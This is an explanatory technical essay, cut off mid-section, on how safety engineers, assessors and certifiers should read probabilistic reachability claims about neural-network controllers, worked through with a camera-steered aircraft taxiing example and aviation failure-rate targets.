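# When safety engineers and certifiers accept probabilistic reachability claims about learned controllers

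## What is claimed, and who has to accept it

A probabilistic reachability claim describes where a machine under automatic control can end up. It consists of a set of states (positions, speeds, headings), a small probability that a run of the machine leaves that set, and a degree of confidence that comes from the statistics behind the probability. Engineers make such claims mainly about learned controllers, which contain a neural network and get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An engineer can often prove that no run of a simple controller leaves the safe states, but for a network that steers from camera images, such a proof is usually unavailable or holds only for a much simplified model. The engineer has a large number of test runs instead, and someone has to decide whether they are enough evidence.

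### An aircraft that steers by camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, is a common test case in this field. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A handwritten control rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

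The steering moves the aircraft, the new position changes the next image, and the next image changes the steering. A controller and the physical system it steers form a *closed loop* when each acts on the other over time.

How often an aircraft leaves the pavement depends on the sequence of its vision network's errors, not only on how frequent they are. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted headings into three classes and checked the network against 11,108 images. For one class, the network's estimate was correct only 67.5% of the time. The next image may correct a bad estimate or lead the network to repeat it, and a string of errors in the same direction will carry the aircraft off the pavement, so one has to run the whole control loop to find out which happens.

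The running example is a loop of this kind. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second for six minutes, covering about 1.8 kilometres, and a run fails if the aircraft is ever more than 8 metres from the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues got the 8-metre limit for staying on the taxiway from their industrial partner. The six minutes and the number of runs given below are illustrative.

### Reachable sets, proved and sampled

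The *reachable set* is the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from given starting states within a given time. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write the set for a single moment t as

R(t) = { Φ(t; t₀, x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, d ∈ D }.

Here X₀ is the set of possible starting states, D is the set of possible disturbances (for the aircraft, these are light, cloud and marks on the tarmac), and Φ maps a starting state at time t₀ and a disturbance to the state at time t. The safety question then becomes the geometric question of whether the sets of reachable states over the six minutes all fit inside the 16-metre strip.

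Engineers can rarely compute the exact reachable set of a real system, so they approximate it in one of two quite different ways.

The older way gives a *sound bound*, a computed set that provably contains every reachable state of a model. Such a bound is hard to compute for a camera-based loop because, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains, there is no formula for a real camera that a computer could apply to a whole set of positions at once. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got round this for the taxiing problem by training a second network to produce plausible runway images from a position, a heading and two extra numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They joined this image generator to the taxiing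 network and divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they computed the largest and smallest steering angles that the joined networks could produce, then marked every cell that the aircraft might occupy one step later. Where the calculation was inexact they rounded outwards, so they could mark extra cells but never miss a reachable one.

For an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the reachable set shrank towards the centreline. It stopped changing after 16 seconds, so it holds for all later times.

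Katz and colleagues proved their result only for images that the generator can produce, and they had trained the generator on simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof tractable, including shrinking the images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones.

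Sound bounds tend to become loose or take too much computation as networks get larger and runs get longer. Each step of the calculation starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the overestimates compound. Cutting the problem into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) needed 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time to settle one emergency-braking problem with 32 × 32 grey images and a run of just under 12 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four sound tools on 12 problems in which no controller had more than a thousand neurons. The longest run was 40 seconds, for a spacecraft docking, and no tool proved that problem as posed. One tool's computed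 set "explodes over time" there, although Sasaki and colleagues mostly attribute the failure to the unusual form of the safety condition. The taxiing result shows that a long run can be manageable, because the set stops growing when the controller reliably pulls the aircraft back to the middle. Full-size camera images, and the larger networks that read them, are harder to handle than long runs.

So engineers turn to sampling. They draw starting states and conditions at random from a stated distribution, run the loop many times, and record the states it reaches. They can then fit a set around the recorded runs, or choose a set in advance and count how many runs leave it. Neither method requires knowledge of the network's internals. The result is a *coverage* guarantee, which states that a new run drawn from the same distribution stays inside the set with probability at least 1−ε. The small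 ε is the *violation probability*, the largest share of runs that the claim allows to leave the set.

Sampling can indicate that a controller fails a requirement as well as that it meets one. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for this kind of check, tests TaxiNet with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and 10 degrees off course, and after 100 metres of taxiing, its likelihood of being within 1 metre of the line was below 90%.

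Sampling can miss the edges of the set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, note that a set with excellent coverage can still miss a thin region far from the rest, because few runs ever go there. They also show that the number of runs needed to recover the true shape to within a distance r grows, in the worst case, like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run, and L measures how quickly neighbouring states can move apart. This growth is exponential in both dimension and time, a problem that sound methods largely share. Sampling takes little compute only because estimating how many runs leave the set is easier than finding everywhere they could go.

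Some methods combine statistical and sound analysis. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure the perception network's estimation error statistically, then use a sound method to carry it through the known equations of motion, so the perception error is the only source of chance.

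### The claim

Suppose now that the developer of the taxiing system simulates 13,809 independent six-minute runs and that in none of them does the aircraft leave the taxiway. The developer then claims:

*With confidence 1−10⁻⁶, at most one run in 1,000 leaves the taxiway.*

Here ε is 0.001. The *confidence*, written 1−β, is the probability, over repetitions of the sampling, that the method yields a true coverage statement. According to a formula that Dietrich and colleagues give for fresh test samples, 13,809 is the smallest number of failure-free runs that supports this pair of values.

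The formula applies only if the runs are fresh. The developer fixed the set (the taxiway) beforehand, so every run could count as a test of it. If the developer had used the same runs to retrain the network or to choose the set's boundary, the formula would no longer apply, even with 13,809 clean runs.

### Who judges it

The developer's own safety engineer is the first person to handle the claim, and usually writes it. Besides knowing whether the controller passed, the engineer needs to know the lighting and the position on the taxiway when a run left it, because someone has to fix the fault.

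An independent assessor, who did not design the system and does not answer to those who did, has to be able to find out whether the claim is wrong. The assessor needs the simulator, the code that sampled the conditions, and a full log of runs, including any that the developer discarded. A batch of 13,809 runs without a failure is weak evidence if four earlier batches had failures.

The certifier is the authority or independent body that decides whether the evidence meets the rules. For aircraft in the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its rule for the systems of large aeroplanes ties the permitted probability of a failure to how bad the consequences would be, so a certifier needs a claim that can be checked against that limit. The applicant still has to persuade the certifier, because a probability alone does not settle whether a system complies. The FAA's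 *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft of its guidance on that rule that it has since issued in final form, offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, and treats engineering and operational judgment as the basis of any such showing. In the original version of the guidance, the FAA wrote that its analytical tools should "supplement, but not replace, the judgment of the FAA certification personnel".

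A court is the last to consider the claim, after an aircraft has left the taxiway and perhaps hit something. The claim may still be true, because it allowed for one such run in 1,000. The court's questions will depend on the country and the kind of case, but they will often include what the developer knew at the time, what more the developer could have done, and who decided that one in 1,000 was acceptable. To answer them, the court needs dated records that give the reasons for decisions.

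### The assurance argument

The reachability claim alone is of little use to these people. They read an *assurance argument*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that the system is safe enough to steer this type of aircraft on the taxiways of one named airport, in daylight, with a pilot on board. That claim would depend on four others: the developer has identified how taxiing can hurt someone, the aircraft seldom leaves the taxiway, the pilot notices if it begins to drift and can take over in time, and the software in the aircraft is the same as the software in the tests. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the 13,809 runs support only the claim that the aircraft seldom leaves the taxiway.

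The runs took place in a simulator, so the argument also needs evidence that the simulator's images resemble what the wing camera records. If that evidence is poor, the statistics are still correct but are of little use for judging the aircraft. The main reason to write down an argument is to make this kind of dependence visible to a reader looking for weaknesses.

### Random faults and systematic errors

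A further difficulty comes from the history of safety standards. Engineers divide failures into two classes, which the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, also distinguishes. *Random hardware failures* arise from physical faults, such as wear, and occur at unpredictable times. *Systematic failures* come from mistakes in specification or design and occur whenever the circumstances that trigger them recur. For example, a camera connector cracking after 4,000 hours is a random failure, while a network's inability to handle a shadow is systematic.

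TaxiNet had trouble with shadows. Fremont and colleagues ran about 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. They deliberately included starts up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Performance was erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and the erratic behaviour disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failing runs they had found succeeded, so the failures came from the network's estimates and not from a worn or broken part.

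The network produces the same wrong estimate every time it is given the same image, so the probability of failure depends on how often such images turn up. The one-in-1,000 rate therefore applies to the network under a particular mix of conditions, and it changes if the mix changes. The original TaxiNet would have failed at a different rate for an operator that taxis mostly on sunny afternoons than for one that taxis at noon. The relevant mix is the *operational distribution*, which is how often each condition occurs in real use, as opposed to in the test sample.

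According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from a safety consultancy, the functional-safety standards committees decided to count random failures in the failure-rate calculation and leave out systematic ones, because they thought a suitable change could fix a systematic fault permanently. That is often true of a wrong line of code but only partly true of a trained network. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a new, more varied set of images, and the share of runs that left the runway fell to 3.9%, or to 0.6% when they spread the training conditions more evenly. Retraining fixed the problem with shadows but not the one at the runway crossing. Some weaknesses remain after such retraining, perhaps in places where nobody has looked, and a coverage claim bounds how often they cause failures. A certifier may fairly object that this gives a probability for the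 kind of failure that the standards were meant to keep out of the calculation.

### The questions an assessor asks

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, auditing the simulator is of little use if one excursion in 1,000 runs is already far more than the rules allow.

1. What do the one in 1,000 and the 1−10⁻⁶ each mean, and what does each leave open?
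2. Is one excursion in 1,000 six-minute runs rare enough to meet the failure rate that applies?
3. Were the runs independent, did their conditions match real taxiing, and does the simulator behave like the aircraft and its camera?
4. What comparable evidence have certifiers and assessors accepted for aircraft, road vehicles and robots, and what have they turned down?
5. Is the risk that remains tolerable, given what it would cost to reduce it further?

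Two disputes underlie any particular claim. The first is whether coverage can ever replace a worst-case proof. The second is whether guarantees for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, must be probabilistic.

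## Reading coverage and confidence without confusing them

The taxiing developer's claim contains two probabilities about different events. The 0.001 applies to runs of the aircraft, and the 10⁻⁶ applies to repetitions of the whole test. Most misreadings involve applying one of these numbers to the wrong event.

### The two-parameter statement

Write V for the true violation probability, the chance that a new run from the stated distribution leaves the set. Nobody knows V, and the developer wants an upper limit for it. The claim has the form

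*With probability at least 1−β over the draw of the N test runs, V ≤ ε.*

Statisticians call this kind of statement *probably approximately correct*. It is "approximately" correct because the set may miss a share ε of runs, and "probably" correct because an unlucky sample can make the statement false. If an engineer fits the set to the sampled runs, both the set and V change with each new sample. The taxiway is fixed, so in that case V depends only on the controller and its conditions, and only the test result varies with the sample.

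The rule for a test without failures takes three lines to derive. A run stays inside the set with probability 1−V, so N independent runs all stay inside with probability (1−V)ᴺ. If the claim is false, V is greater than ε, and this probability is less than (1−ε)ᴺ. The developer therefore needs enough runs to make (1−ε)ᴺ no greater than β, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13.8155 / 0.0010005 = 13,808.6, which rounds up to the developer's 13,809 clean runs. When ε is small, the required N is approximately ln(1/β)/ε.

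A test with some failures can still support a claim, though a weaker one. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the general formula for k failures in N runs, which asks for an ε that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is ε. One failure in 13,809 runs would raise the taxiing developer's ε from 0.001 to about 0.0012. To keep ε at 0.001 while allowing one failure, the developer would have to plan about 16,700 runs from the start. If the developer adds the extra 2,900 runs only after seeing a failure, the controller gets two chances to pass, which raises β to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

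The letters vary between documents. Some papers write δ for β or α for ε. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses ε for a generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data, not a failure probability.

### Confidence is cheap and coverage is expensive

The required number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/β but in direct proportion to 1/ε. The table gives the number of failure-free runs required for several pairs of ε and β.

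| β | ε = 1 in 100 | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻³ | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 | 13,809 | 138,149 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2,750 | 27,618 | 276,297 |

Reducing the rate of false claims from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of runs needed. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs, whatever the confidence.

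Lin and Bansal's data show the same thing. They tested a learned safe set for three vehicles that have to avoid each other, and 731 of 3,684,118 sampled starts led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Raising the confidence to 1−10⁻¹⁶, the value they use in most of the paper, lowers that figure only to about 99.973%. Lin and Bansal remark that 1−β is then so close to 1 that it has no practical importance. This is a sensible way to choose β, because it leaves ε as the only number to argue about. The claim as a whole is still less certain than 1−10⁻¹⁶, because the chance of a bug in the simulator is far greater than 10⁻¹⁶.

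A small β also lets a developer compare candidate sets on the same test runs. To try 100 candidates and keep the best, the developer can give each one a hundredth of β. For the taxiing values, this requires 4,603 extra runs.

The runs that test the set and the runs that shape it must come from the same total. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) divided 3,000 simulated runs of a chaotic oscillator between the two jobs, with β = 10⁻⁹. An even split gave ε = 0.018. Keeping only ten runs for testing gave ε = 0.874, the lowest value that ten test runs can give at that confidence, even when none leaves the set.

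### The conformal guarantee is an average

Many papers on learned controllers use *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a sample of past errors into a boundary for the next one. The engineer scores each of K calibration runs, for example by the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1−α, the engineer sets the boundary at the score in position (K+1)(1−α), rounded up. With 999 runs and α = 0.01, that is the 990th smallest score, and nine runs lie beyond it. By the theorem, a new run then falls within the boundary with probability at least 99%.

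That 99% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. According to *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026), it applies to a "not-yet-calibrated" predictor. Once the engineer has drawn the 999 runs, the boundary has a fixed coverage, which may be higher or lower than 99%.

The variation in coverage can be calculated exactly if the scores vary continuously. For each calibration run, the share of all possible runs that score lower is then a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The boundary's coverage is the 990th smallest of 999 such shares, so it follows the Beta(990, 10) distribution, whose mean is 0.99. About 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 99%, and about 7% give coverage below 98.5%, so that runs cross the boundary more than one and a half times as often as the nominal 1%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported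 Beta Laws* (2026) calls this "bad calibration" and notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean. The engineer cannot tell from the 999 runs whether they are one of the bad samples.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to get a two-parameter statement from the same method by moving the boundary outwards until coverage falls below 1−ε in at most a fraction β of samples. With the boundary at the largest of the 999 scores, coverage falls below 99% in only about 0.004% of samples. Moving the boundary outwards also makes the set larger, so it may no longer fit on the taxiway.

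Researchers call the averaged guarantee *marginal* coverage and the two-parameter one *training-conditional* or sample-conditional coverage. The two converge slowly as the number of calibration runs grows. For 95% coverage and β = 10⁻⁹, Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 runs to keep the actual coverage within five percentage points of the target, and 72,347 to keep it within half a point.

### Five wrong sentences

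Suppose a test shows that at most one run in 1,000 leaves the taxiway (ε = 10⁻³), and the test had at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing a controller that does worse (β = 10⁻⁶). At an airport with 200 such runs a day, this allows an excursion every five days on average. Reporting the result as "The chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway is one in a million" mistakes β for the failure probability. The error can be much larger, because reducing β takes few additional samples. Lin and Bansal's case studies pair β = 10⁻¹⁶ with ε = 10⁻⁴, so the same mistake there would understate the bound on the failure probability by a factor of 10¹².

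The statement "the system is 99.8999% safe" comes from multiplying 0.999 by 0.999999. The two numbers should be reported separately, as coverage of at least 99.9% with confidence 1−10⁻⁶. When the engineer fits the set to the sample, the product (1−ε)(1−β) is a lower bound on coverage averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure. For a fixed set such as the taxiway, the product is meaningless. If the true violation probability is 1%, it is 1% in every repetition, so averaging can't raise coverage to 99.8999%. Adding ε and β into one "risk" of 0.001001 has the same defect.

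A recent theorem in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this multiplication. The method puts conformal margins around a learned model's predictions and checks, for 2,000 sampled starting states, whether the resulting sets touch anything unsafe. To get a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, the theorem takes the share of starts that pass, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and multiplies the result by (1−α)(1−δ), where δ corresponds to β. With the paper's values of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and every start passing, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.829. But an unlucky draw of starting states can make the first factor far too high, and multiplying by 0.95 does not prevent that. The 0.95 belongs outside the bound, as the confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 0.873.

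Coverage is an average over starting states and conditions. Coverage of 99.9% means that the aircraft stays on the taxiway in 99.9% of runs over the stated mix of starting positions, not from every starting position. This can be true even if one run in 1,000 begins at a spot from which the aircraft always leaves the taxiway. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, so both groups may be unhappy with the 5% figure.

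This problem is worst for rare conditions. If the sun is low in 1% of taxiing runs, only about 138 of the 13,809 test runs include it. Even if none of those 138 runs fails, they support only ε = 0.095 at the same confidence, or nearly one failure in ten. An engineer who cares about low sun therefore has to test it with a separate sample. Doing this for every starting state isn't feasible without further assumptions. Vovk proved that if a method guarantees coverage at each individual input for any distribution, the set it returns for a continuous quantity must usually be infinitely large.

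The bound from Ma and colleagues also depends on this point. Their theorem assumes that the conformal margins hold with probability 1−α for every fixed starting state, but calibration on randomly drawn starts guarantees this only on average over starts. With the average, one has to subtract α instead of multiplying by 1−α, which gives 0.970 − 0.1 = 0.870. The published formula gives a lower figure, 0.829, so it does not overstate safety when nearly all starts pass. However, it lacks a clear statement of what the figure is a probability of.

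A test of 2,995 clean runs gives ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence, which means that a controller with a failure rate above one in 1,000 would have passed less than 5% of the time. Confidence describes how the method performs over repeated tests. The probability that this particular controller's rate is below one in 1,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on a prior, a judgment of how likely the various failure rates were before the test. Suppose that nine in ten controllers at this stage of development fail once in about 900 runs (a rate of 0.0011) and the tenth fails once in 10,000. A controller with the higher rate passes the test 3.7% of the time, and one with the lower rate passes 74% of the time. Among controllers that pass, 31% have a rate above one in 1,000, not the 5% that someone might infer from the confidence level.

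A theorem in Lin and Bansal's paper is easy to misread this way. It says that the safe fraction of the set is "distributed according to the Beta distribution" with parameters N−k and k+1. The set is already fixed, so its safe fraction is a single unknown number and has no distribution unless someone supplies a prior. A uniform prior would give almost the same formula, Beta(N−k+1, k+1), so the theorem reads like a posterior even though its derivation uses no prior.

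Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found the underlying mistake in this paper and two other papers on safety verification. Conformal prediction guarantees that a predicted *set of outcomes* contains the next outcome, and it can meet this guarantee by sometimes predicting "safe or unsafe", which is always right. In their smallest example there are two calibration runs, each of which fails with unknown probability b. The method predicts "safe" unless both runs fail, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe". The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−E in at least a share E² of samples. When b is greater than E, the only samples that reach this coverage are those where both runs fail and the prediction is useless. In that case, an engineer who sees one success and one failure, reads the prediction "safe",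 and concludes that b is at most E is wrong.

Dietrich and colleagues also object that Lin and Bansal set the conformal error rate from the number of failures they observed, although the theorem requires it to be chosen beforehand. Their repaired version allows for every possible number of failures but gives a looser bound (0.0280 instead of 0.0226 with 1,500 runs). Lin and Bansal's numerical bounds still hold for a set chosen before the test, because the binomial formula gives them without any conformal argument. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial confidence intervals for this purpose.

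In the claim "The aircraft stays on the taxiway, at 99.9% confidence," the word "confidence" means coverage. The conformal literature, including Vovk, does call 1−ε the "confidence level", but in a safety claim this usage hides the fact that the second number, the confidence in that coverage, is missing.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer a simulated car past three obstacles to a target. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting points, and all succeeded. They report that any future run is "certified" to stay within the safe sets and reach the target, "at 99.9% confidence". The 99.9% is marginal conformal coverage. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 clean runs give only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. A controller that fails one run in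 500 would pass the same test about one time in seven. To claim 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, Xu and colleagues would have needed 6,905 clean runs from each starting point. Their 1,000 runs do support 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.69%, or about one in 145.

Lin and Bansal use "confidence" for both coverage and confidence in a single caption. The caption gives the "confidence" 1−β as 0.9, then bounds the safe fraction "with at least 1−ε = 0.99979 (99.979%) confidence". The correct statement is that, with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

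### How trained people read confidence statements

These slips appear in papers by researchers who work with probability professionally, and surveys in other fields suggest that such slips are common. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. It then listed six false statements about the interval, with instructions saying that all, several or none might be correct.

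First-year students who had not yet taken a course on statistical inference accepted an average of 3.51 of the six false statements, and researchers accepted 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and those who rated their statistical experience higher did no better (the correlation was 0.04). Among the researchers, 59% accepted the statement that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying inside the professor's interval, which confuses confidence with a posterior belief.

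Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents might have read the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data supported this, and that the proposed readings merely restated the definition of a confidence interval. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the design may have produced the result, and that accepting some of the items does not prove a misunderstanding. They ran a new version that included two correct statements, to compare how often people accepted true and false ones.

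The objection has some force. One of the six statements counted as false was that we can be "95% confident" that the professor's interval contains the true mean, and 55% of researchers accepted it. By that standard, the taxiing developer's claim, "With confidence 1−10⁻⁶, at most one run in 1,000 leaves the taxiway", is also suspect, although a careful reader can interpret it correctly. It is harder to excuse the 59% who accepted a statement giving the probability that the true mean lies in the interval.

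The wider literature supports this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods. It found misunderstandings in every group, and people often mistook confidence intervals for probability ranges or forecasts of future results. The studies differed too much to combine into one error rate, and some used unclear questions or marked a wrong answer as correct. The participants were mostly students, psychologists and medical staff, so the review gives no error rate for safety engineers or certifiers. Still, a developer would be rash to assume that an assessor will read "confidence" as intended.

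### A sentence to use

The safest wording says what the developer fixed in advance, what the test found, and which event each probability belongs to:

> Before drawing the test runs, we fixed [the controller version] and [the set]. We drew [N] independent runs of [duration] from [the distribution], and [k] of them left the set. From this we conclude that at most [ε] of runs from that distribution leave the set. This method gives a false limit in at most [β] of repeated tests. The limit applies on average over [the starting states and conditions] and may not hold for each of them.

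For the taxiing aircraft it reads:

> Before drawing the test runs, we fixed the controller software and the 16-metre strip. We then drew 13,809 independent six-minute runs from the simulator's stated mix of starting positions, light and weather, and none left the strip. We conclude that at most 1 in 1,000 runs from that mix leaves the strip. This method gives a false limit in at most 1 in 1,000,000 repeated tests. The limit applies to the average over the mix and may not hold for a particular starting position, light level or type of weather.

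## Comparing the claim with a required failure rate

The taxiing developer claims that at most one six-minute run in 1,000 leaves the taxiway. That is rare enough if it meets the *failure-rate target*, the highest rate of dangerous failure that a rule or standard allows. Most targets are per hour and the claim is per run, so the assessor usually has to convert one before comparing them.

### The targets

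The FAA grades failure conditions by their effects in its final guidance on aircraft systems (August 2024). A *major* condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure someone. A *hazardous* one may kill or seriously injure a few people, and a *catastrophic* one kills several, usually with the loss of the aircraft. EASA uses the same grades and numbers.

Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) lists the levels with their failure ranges. ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of machine controls by performance level (PL), and ISO 26262 grades those of road vehicles by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

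| Standard | Grades, loosest first | Upper limit on dangerous failures | Limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes (FAA, EASA) | major; hazardous; catastrophic | 10⁻⁵; 10⁻⁷; 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | each failure condition |
| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 1; 2; 3; 4 | 10⁻⁵; 10⁻⁶; 10⁻⁷; 10⁻⁸ per hour | each safety function |
| IEC 61508, occasional demands | SIL 1; 2; 3; 4 | 10⁻¹; 10⁻²; 10⁻³; 10⁻⁴ per demand | each safety function |
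| ISO 13849 | PL a; b; c; d; e | 10⁻⁴; 10⁻⁵; 3 × 10⁻⁶; 10⁻⁶; 10⁻⁷ per hour | each safety function |
| ISO 26262 hardware metric | ASIL B and C; D | 10⁻⁷; 10⁻⁸ per hour | each safety goal, random hardware faults only |

The aviation figures are order-of-magnitude values. For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

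### Converting the taxiing claim

An aircraft moving at 5 metres a second is travelling at about 10 knots. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), a practice agreed between the Brazilian, Canadian, European and American authorities, classifies leaving the runway or taxiway sideways as at least major at up to 30 knots, at least hazardous at up to 60 knots, and catastrophic above that. Speed alone does not determine the class, and an earlier FAA policy treated uncontrolled excursions as hazardous even at low taxiing speeds unless the applicant could justify a less severe class. The target is therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour if the authority accepts the minimum class of major, and 10⁻⁷ if it treats the excursion as hazardous.

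Each run lasts six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, so one excursion in 1,000 runs is one in 100 hours of taxiing. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is 100,000 times the stricter target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target, the developer needs ε = 10⁻⁸ per run. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes ln(20)/10⁻⁸, or about 3 × 10⁸, clean runs, and the developer has 13,809.

This conversion treats an hour of taxiing as ten separate six-minute runs like those in the test. It doesn't cover an aircraft that taxis for an hour without a break, because faults that build up over time may not appear in six minutes. Daniels and Tudor likewise argue that running a million copies of any software for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour.

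For failures that can happen only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight, and the applicant divides the failure probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length. Dividing by the actual length would make a taxiing system look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, even though the taxiing was the same. For an aircraft that uses the system once per flight, the developer's claim becomes 10⁻³ per flight hour. The table shows how much the choice of unit matters.

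| Target | ε per run, counting taxiing hours | Clean runs at 95% | ε per run, counting flights | Clean runs at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |

If the aircraft uses the system both to leave the gate and to return to it, each ε in the per-flight column halves and the number of runs doubles. The aviation targets also don't include a confidence level, so the applicant has to agree on one with the authority. Keeping the developer's original confidence level of 1−10⁻⁶ would multiply every run count by 4.6.

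On the most favourable reading, the claim misses the required failure rate by a factor of 100. The developer could close that gap with 300,000 runs, or 30,000 hours of simulated taxiing, which 100 computers working in real time would finish in under two weeks.

Two other parts of the FAA's guidance limit what the developer may do with the number. Under the first, the developer can't claim 10⁻⁵ by multiplying one in 1,000 by the chance that the pilot fails to catch the drift, say one in 100, because the FAA does not consider such estimates of crew error feasible. If the crew can recognise the problem and correct it without excessive workload, the developer may assume in the analysis that they will. Otherwise, the developer has to change the design.

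The other concerns the weather and light. If an aircraft is designed to meet a condition, such as flight in cloud, the analysis should usually assume that the condition is present. If an authority treats low sun this way, the figure to compare with the target comes from the low-sun runs alone rather than the average over all runs. The developer's sample has 138 low-sun runs, which support only ε = 0.095.

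### Rates for hardware, rigour for software

Even if the developer does all the runs and reaches the target, the certifier may reject the result as evidence about the network, because aviation authorities wrote these limits for a different kind of failure.

The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, which includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Either can cause a failure condition, but the FAA applies the numerical limit on that condition only to "statistically controllable" contributors. For design errors in complex systems that can't be exhaustively tested, it directs applicants to *development assurance*, which is planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes. This work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse, and the required rigor is set by *development assurance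 levels* from E (lowest) to A (highest).

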